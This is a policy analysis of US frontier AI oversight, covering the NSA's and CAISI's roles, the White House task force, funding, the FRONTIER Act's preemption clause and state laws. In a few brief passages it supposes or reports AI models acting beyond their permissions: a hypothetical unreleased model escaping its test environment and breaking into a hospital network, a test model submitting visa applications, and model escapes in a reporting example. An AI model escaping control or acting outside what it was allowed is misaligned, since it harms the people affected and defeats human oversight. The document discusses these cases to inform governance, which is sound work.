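| Deciding | The NSA director designates models; the Commerce Department decides on export licenses | No official has a specific power to stop a release at home | The NSA judges models' hacking ability and also hacks foreign networks |
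| Enforcing | BIS enforces export controls; the Justice Department prosecutes criminal users | No agency can fine a developer for breaking the White House accord | The Commerce Department also promotes American exports |

CAISI's double role could affect what developers are willing to show it. A company that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is also giving it to the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. CAISI did not issue that order, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to share less.

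Suppose that in January 2027 a developer discovers that an unreleased model has left its test environment and broken into a hospital's network through an unknown software flaw. The developer could report the flaw to Treasury's clearinghouse, ask CISA to help the hospital, warn the White House task force, and ask the NSA whether the model is covered. If the model also seemed able to provide dangerous information about pathogens, CAISI would be the natural agency to test it. But none of these five bodies is responsible for deciding whether the developer may keep using the model internally.

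### The White House task force

Trump created the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, at the start of October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary; Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, who became chair of the Federal Trade Commission the same year. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organizations and AI companies among those the group will consult.

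Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibility, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the task force is also meant to prevent overregulation. These jobs may conflict, since a group that starts out worried about overregulation may not be the best judge of how much the government should do.

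The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, had the first report). The window closes on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
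- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both civilian and military or harmful uses
- control of models, and accountability for them

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the other tasks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building the reporting channel, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

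According to Stan, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or a refusal to accept responsibility. But the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning depends on powers the government already has, such as export controls and its choice of suppliers. Putting a defense official in charge of the channel is also awkward, because the Defense Department barred its contractors from doing business with Anthropic earlier in the year. A company with that history might hesitate to send the department its worst news.

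PCAST's membership raises a different problem. The 13 members named in MeriTalk's *Trump names tech executives to PCAST* include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google, three of the six companies that signed the accord. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) science-policy news service counted only one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis. None of the 13 is best known as a biologist, though the White House said it would appoint more members.

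Executives who have built large computing systems could contribute a lot on cybersecurity. But if they also worked on accountability, some of them would be advising the government on how strictly to treat their own companies. They could leave accountability to others, and the task force could publish the names of everyone who worked on each part.

By early December the task force had no public findings from PCAST. Its main public result was a set of dates for the accord, which the companies agreed to on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies but has no general authority over the Commerce Department, Treasury or private companies, so when agencies disagree, Clayton will have to persuade them or ask Trump to step in.

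### Money and staff

CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the government hired a director for the center in April and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

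CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If an expert costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $10 million pays for 40 experts, with nothing left for computing power or laboratory work.

A rough estimate of the workload shows how little that is. METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If five developers each released four major models a year, and CAISI spent that much effort on each of four dangers for every model, the work would take 2,240 person-weeks, or about 49 people working 46 weeks each. CAISI also tests Chinese models and writes guidance, so it would need more staff than that or have to do shallower reviews.

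A bill from Rep. Obernolte would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient." He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million, which would exceed the British budget, and to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both. Even if the bill passes, it would only authorize the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

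Executive Order 14409 has the same problem on a larger scale because it gives agencies new duties without new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury did not specifically request fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It is also unclear who will pay for the expanded cybersecurity services for states and local authorities, or which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. An agency that gets new duties without funding has to take people from other work or do the new work badly.

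In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News describes the arrangement as informal. Supporters think it could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry.

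The critics have a point, but CAISI had already stopped publishing its assessments in June, when it still reported to the Commerce Department. Who its staff report to probably matters less than whether they can publish, because an official can quietly soften an internal memo, but changing a published test result invites questions.

### Who should lead

The case for having the security agencies test models is that they know how real attacks work. The NSA employs skilled hackers, has intelligence on foreign governments' plans, and can test a model against flaws it could never show a private evaluator. It also has secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which a new office would take years to acquire. If hacking is the most urgent danger, giving the job to the NSA is the quickest way to get competent tests.

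But the NSA has little reason to be good at judging whether a model could help someone make a biological virus. Its own interests also conflict with overseeing models. Because it breaks into foreign networks, it might prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret, while Treasury's clearinghouse exists to get flaws patched. In a separate June memorandum, NSPM-11, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so the NSA has reasons to want powerful models as well as to worry about them.

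OpenAI instead proposed, in a June 2026 blueprint, making CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. Developers would have to submit their models before release. OpenAI argues that only the federal government can combine classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and hacking, secure computing and cooperation with allies. CAISI could also publish its work more easily than the NSA, and it already has agreements with five developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations.

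Under the blueprint, though, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluation would therefore bind developers only when CAISI had the capacity to finish it on time. With CAISI's budget at $10 million, a developer could often wait for the deadline to pass. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it was measuring. Khan thinks the government could instead acquire the access and talent to evaluate models on its own, and that this might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors because there are only about five leading laboratories.

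Anthropic published a competing plan eight days later. It would follow the Federal Aviation Administration's approach and let the government block or reverse the deployment of an AI model that failed its tests. That would give CAISI, or whoever ran the tests, far more power, and a mistaken test would do more damage.

The FRONTIER Act puts most of the work under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under the earlier June draft, CAISI itself would have certified the outside verifiers and received their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Moving the licensing to an Under Secretary makes sense, because developers may be franker with CAISI if it cannot issue licenses or penalties.

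The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the best case for the bill's design. Private verifiers would supply the expertise and compete to improve their methods. The Commerce Department would set the criteria for licenses and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. The government would need far fewer experts, who are scarce, than if it tested every model itself. The attorney general would seek the fines, which would separate enforcement from supervision.

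The FRONTIER Act would still need a functioning office very quickly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that the Act does too little to establish one. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set up incident reporting, write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, define substantial changes to a model and issue licensing rules for verifiers. The office would begin with no staff or experience. Congress could reduce the risk by funding the office before the deadlines start, or by lending it staff from CAISI.

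Rep. Trahan's November proposal would create an Office of AI Security whose head would need Senate confirmation. This would let senators question a nominee in public about investments, past employers and plans before that person had any power over AI companies. A confirmed head might also find it easier to resist a Commerce Secretary who wanted to favor a company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would choose the Under Secretary, although most under secretaries elsewhere in government need Senate confirmation.

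Senate confirmation can take months, and a president can fire a confirmed official as easily as Trump's administration fired CAISI's director in April. A vacancy would be particularly damaging if the law let only the head of the office issue licenses or order fixes. The law should therefore name a career official to take over automatically, with full powers, until the Senate confirms someone.

The best arrangement would probably split the work. The NSA could design and run the hacking tests, and a much larger CAISI could test for other dangers and publish what it safely can. A Senate-confirmed official outside both agencies could decide what a developer must do about the results. This would cost more than any single-agency design and would sometimes be slower, but no agency would be judging a model it hoped to use.

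### The threshold and the verdict

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director both setting the hacking threshold and applying it. The director must consult other officials, but they are a weak check because they all work for the government and may not know how the benchmark works.

A director could change the threshold after seeing a model's score. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a model scores 48. A director who wanted to see the model could lower the threshold to 45. If a favored company's model scored 55, a director who wanted to spare the company could raise the threshold to 60. Because the process is classified, the public would not know. A simple remedy would be to write down the threshold before each test and keep a dated record of every change for the intelligence committees in Congress.

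An honest mistake may be more likely. If a fault in a simulated network made the last stage of an attack impossible, every model would fail, and the network's builders might conclude that no model was dangerous. An outsider would be more likely to ask why no model ever finished the attack.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as assessors of the evaluation standards. It names four candidates: a MITRE center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as in FedRAMP, the federal program in which outside assessors check cloud services before officials authorize them.

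This would help with technical mistakes, but the assessors would be less independent than they sound. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department. The NSA also sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. A laboratory that depends on the Energy Department would be a better check on the NSA. The director should also have to answer an assessor's objections in writing, because otherwise the NSA could ignore them.

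Having one agency both run tests and set standards is not unusual. ABC News cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards. But that agency publishes its crash data, so carmakers and independent engineers can find its mistakes. The NSA cannot be that open about a test of hacking ability, so an outside assessor is more important there than for cars.

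The federation would also have NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get covered models early. The criteria would depend on what an organization does. For example, NIST might require a water utility to serve more than 100,000 people and have staff who can install patches quickly. The government and the developer would still choose the partners, but an excluded utility could see which requirement it failed to meet.

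### Which committees should oversee all this

Congress divides responsibility for AI much as the executive branch does. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees NIST, Armed Services and Intelligence oversee the NSA, Homeland Security oversees CISA, and Banking handles export controls. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan.

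Senators disagree about whether to create a select committee solely for AI. The case for one rests on the division of functions in the table above. The hospital break-in could concern at least four standing committees, and each might hear from the agency it oversees without realizing that nobody had decided what to do with the model. A single committee could question Clayton, the NSA director, the acting head of CAISI and the Commerce Secretary together. It could also hire technical staff whom no existing committee could justify on its own.

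The case against a select committee is that standing committees already write the laws and know the agencies. A select committee could only investigate and recommend unless the Senate gave it the power to send bills to the floor, as it has with the Intelligence Committee. Its members would also need time to learn the subject, and committee chairs rarely give up jurisdiction willingly.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, supports new laws and executive action on frontier AI. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. Cantwell could become chair in January, when Democrats take control.

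Cantwell also joined Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, in a letter urging Clayton and Kratsios to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). The letter suggests that standing committees can cooperate on letters without a new body, but a joint hearing would be a better test. The committees could hold one soon after 12 February, when the task force's 120 days end.

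## Dividing authority between the federal government and the states

State laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. Trump has tried to weaken such laws by executive order, and some members of Congress want to replace part of them with federal rules. Others want federal rules that leave the states free to require more.

### Four arrangements and one incident

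When Congress passes a federal rule, it can choose not to mention the states, displace their rules, or set a minimum that states can exceed. A state can also decide to accept compliance with a federal rule as compliance with its own.

Suppose a state requires a report within 72 hours and a federal rule allows 10 days. At noon on Monday, 7 June 2027, a developer learns of an incident that both rules cover.

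| Arrangement | State report due | Federal report due |
|---|---|---|
| Separate laws, with no mention of the states in the federal one | Noon on 10 June | Noon on 17 June |
| Federal law displaces the state rule | None | Noon on 17 June |
| Federal floor | Noon on 10 June | Noon on 17 June |
| State accepts an equivalent federal rule | Noon on 10 June, because 10 days is too slow to be equivalent | Noon on 17 June |

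Separate laws and a federal floor give the same deadlines here, but an express floor would rule out one legal challenge to the state deadline. If Congress doesn't say whether states can set stricter deadlines, the developer can argue that the state deadline interferes with a federal decision to give companies 10 days to investigate. That argument is weak, since the developer can obey both rules by filing early, but a judge might accept it.

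The last arrangement helps only if the federal rule is about as strict as the state's. If the federal deadline were 48 hours, the developer could satisfy both governments with one filing by noon on 9 June.

SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirement by complying with a federal law that California has designated. A developer that chooses this route violates California law if it breaks the federal rule. The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify, because its deadline is shorter than California's and its list of incidents is broader. The developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports.

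### The executive order of December 2025

In 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Forty state attorneys general objected, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah (KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*). The Senate removed the ban in July. On 11 December, Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress.

An executive order cannot displace a state law, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

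Two Supreme Court cases about California laws on pigs suggest why the lawsuits are hard to win. In 2012 the Court struck down a law on slaughtering pigs that could not walk, because Congress had expressly barred states from adding to federal slaughterhouse rules. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to a ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Congress had not barred that law, and it has not barred state rules on frontier AI, so a challenge to SB 53 would look more like the 2023 case.

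The funding condition has a similar weakness, since states can argue that Congress never attached it to the broadband money. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration's effort had "stalled in the courts" by June. The effort has not displaced any of the three frontier laws. SB 53 stayed in force throughout 2026, and the governors of New York and Illinois signed their laws after Trump signed the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested each federal attempt since December and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). That claim is slightly too broad, because an agency can displace state law if Congress has authorized it to.

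In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

### Copying state law, then closing the door

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed what it called "reverse federalism." As Khan describes it, Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. This would be easy for companies, which already comply with much of the material, and Congress would be adopting rules that state legislators had debated.

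Copying state laws into federal law and preempting further state rules would preserve what states have learned by the time Congress acts, but stop them from learning more. If Congress had done this with SB 53 when it took effect in January 2026, the whole country would have a 15-day deadline for incident reports, and New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's outside audits would never take effect.

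Two days after OpenAI published the blueprint, Reps. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, frontier or not. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It would not have barred laws on the use of AI or laws of general application. DLA Piper notes that the draft's transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years.

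The sponsors expected the bar on state laws to reach well beyond catastrophic risk. A document from Rep. Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, listed among the laws affected a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It described the three frontier laws as "federalized", meaning that federal law would impose similar duties instead.

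Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the bar would have gone further. To stop states from evading it with clever wording, courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 pig case. A rule for companies that run chatbots might then count as a rule on development if they could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have displaced many state laws on chatbots and children.

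The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, who leads ARI, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock was more favorable, calling it the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because of its preemption. Bullock thought it would be a very reasonable compromise for strong federal rules on catastrophic risk to replace only the state rules on the same subjects.

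### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, or the results of related tests
- outside audits and verification connected with catastrophic risk
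- reporting safety and security incidents to government

States could still protect children, control their own purchases of AI, regulate companies and people who use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The state's nuisance and unfair competition claims against OpenAI could therefore continue, but California might no longer be able to use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice in an unfair competition case.

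The bill does not define "new", and the fate of the existing state laws depends on that word.

| What "new" could mean | SB 53's disclosure rules | Illinois audits, due to begin in 2028 | A stricter state law passed in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted after the federal law | Stay | Probably stay, since Illinois enacted them in 2026 | Displaced |
| Going beyond the federal duties | Stay where they overlap with federal duties | Stay only for developers that also owe a federal audit | Displaced |
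| Any duty that comes from a state | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |

The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which supports the last reading. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws, which is closer to the first. Judges mainly interpret the text, which allows both readings. Congress could settle the question by naming the statutes it wants to displace.

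On the broadest reading, the bill would also create a gap between the end of state requirements and the start of federal ones, because Section 9 would take effect on enactment while the federal duties phase in. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California could lose its incident reports that day, but the federal reporting system would not be due until 28 December 2027 and the first federal frameworks not until July 2028.

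Section 9 also leaves a gap in coverage because it protects every AI developer, not just frontier developers. If a company distilled a dangerous model using 2 × 10^25 operations, too few to make it a frontier model, the FRONTIER Act would not require the company to report an escape, and section 9 would stop a state from requiring it. The clause on incidents isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so it could also block a state rule that made developers of medical AI report software failures.

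Yet section 9 may not preempt the most demanding kind of state law. It covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, so read literally it would displace a state requirement to publish a safety plan but not a state ban on releasing any model able to take over a defended network. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicted with the Act as a whole, and the state would struggle to enforce it without requiring tests. Congress probably did not mean to leave the question to the courts.

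The June draft's bar had an expiry date. Section 9's preemption is narrower but would last until Congress repealed it.

### The part left to state attorneys general

The bill would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. Those who opt in would receive developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries, as well as the independent verifiers' reports, and could sue for the same penalties as the US attorney general. The 47 states without a frontier law would gain from this. Ohio's attorney general, for example, currently has no right to see any of these documents.

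However, the federal government would keep control of the cases. A state would normally have to send its complaint to the federal government before filing, and the US attorney general could join the case. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

If Illinois sues a developer on 1 May for failing to report a stolen model, and the Justice Department files its own case on 1 June, Illinois has to wait. If the department then settles for a small sum and the settlement counts as a binding resolution, Illinois can't seek more. The June draft had a similar arrangement, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described as letting federal officials freeze a state lawsuit at any time.

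Without a rule giving one government priority, fifty attorneys general could seek daily fines for the same late report. But the rule should stop a state case only while federal lawyers are actively pursuing theirs, and a judge should approve any settlement that ends the state's claim. Section 4's clause on federal cases also needs correcting, because it cites the paragraph about state cases.

Some powers would stay entirely federal. State attorneys general could not enforce an emergency order restricting a model. If they thought a developer had blacked out too much of a verifier's public report, they could only ask the Under Secretary of Commerce to review the redactions.

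### The turn toward a federal floor

In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal floor. In the letter, which ARI published, the coalition argued that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". ARI has said it would accept preemption if the federal law met a set of minimum conditions and displaced state rules only on the specific function it had taken over. Under this approach, complying with federal rules would not protect a company from ordinary lawsuits.

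Two House proposals of 19 November would leave room for stronger state laws. Rep. Trahan's revised plan would keep such laws, a considerable change from Trahan's acceptance of the three-year bar in June and section 9 in July. The outline of the SAFE AI Act also sets a minimum that states can exceed. In the announcement from Rep. Jacobs's office, Rep. Maloy, the act's Republican sponsor, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

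As of early December, no federal statute displaces any of the three state laws, and neither November proposal has bill text. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and likely to forestall stronger rules later. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms but says the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

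### What the patchwork costs

Supporters of uniform rules often start with cost. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. If every state wrote its own rules, a developer could spend more on lawyers and less on safety.

The current differences are small. All three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same list of critical safety incidents, and Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical". A company that already complies with California's law would notice these changes in January and after:

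| Difference | Extra work for the company | Would the FRONTIER Act remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| New York wants each subject in the framework described "in detail" | Write one more detailed framework | No, federal officials would set their own minimum |
| New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for incident reports | Report faster | No, the federal deadline is also 72 hours |
| Each state has its own offices for reports | Send copies to several offices | Mostly |
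| New York registers large developers | File a registration | No, there would be a federal registration and fee |
| Illinois requires outside audits from 2028 | Hire an auditor | No, large developers would owe a federal audit |

Suppose the company files internal-use summaries in all three states every quarter. It would make 12 filings a year instead of the four it would make under a single system. If each of the eight extra filings takes 20 hours at $300 an hour, together they cost $48,000, or about 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. An Illinois audit might cost far more, say $2 million, but the FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit of any large developer.

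So cost is a weak reason to displace existing state laws, but a better reason to worry about future ones. If 20 states each required a separate $2 million audit, the same company would spend $40 million a year, or 8 percent of its revenue. States could avoid most of this cost by accepting one another's audits, as they might accept a federal one, but they might not.

Conflicting duties are also mostly a future problem. A company can satisfy both a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline by meeting the shorter one. A conflict would arise if a state required a company to publish something that federal officials wanted kept secret. SB 53 comes close to this because it may require a developer to publish a transparency report when giving a new model to trusted partners for security work. A narrow federal exemption for confidential deployments would solve that problem without displacing the rest of the law.

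### Expertise, experiment and insurance

The need for national security expertise is a stronger argument for federal control. State officials cannot see the NSA's classified tests or intelligence about who is trying to steal a model, and few states could hire a team able to evaluate one. Bullock argues that these limits weaken even a well-written state law. The Illinois act gives no agency express power to write rules for auditors, so developers may hire the least demanding ones. xAI meets California's requirements with a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

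But this argument applies much better to some jobs than to others. Regulators need federal knowledge to decide whether a model could help design a pathogen, or whether to shut it down in an emergency, but they don't need it to check whether a company published the plan it promised or lied to its customers. State attorneys general have brought cases about misleading business claims for decades.

The best argument for state authority is that states have already enacted their laws, while Congress has not enacted the federal bills. States have also learned from one another, as New York and Illinois did by building on California's law. CSIS finds that the state bills that succeeded were modest and close to existing industry practice, which could make them a blueprint for Congress. AEI is generally skeptical of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the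 right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. The states' record makes it harder to believe that they will rush into extreme rules if left alone, though the laws are recent and public alarm is growing.

State rules also serve as a backup if federal oversight fails. Trump canceled Biden's reporting duty on the day he returned to office, and no state official could have stopped him. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department opposed to the law could write standards that require almost nothing or license no verifiers. If section 9 had already displaced the state rules, little oversight would remain. Congress could repair a failed federal system, but it has taken years to get this far, and Bullock worries that a good law for 2026 could lock in rules inadequate for the models of 2029.

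A floor would be harder to pass, however, because many Republicans and companies want preemption in return for accepting federal rules, and Trump would have to sign the bill. If Democrats refuse any preemption, they may get no federal law, leaving the country without the testing and emergency powers that states can't supply.

The most promising compromise would replace state rules with federal ones one function at a time, and only after the federal replacement was working. For example, California would stop collecting incident reports when the Commerce Department began receiving and reviewing them, and could resume if the department stopped. Developers without a matching federal duty would still have to follow the state rule. Companies would get a single set of forms, which is most of what the argument about compliance costs can justify today, and states could still act where federal officials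 had not.
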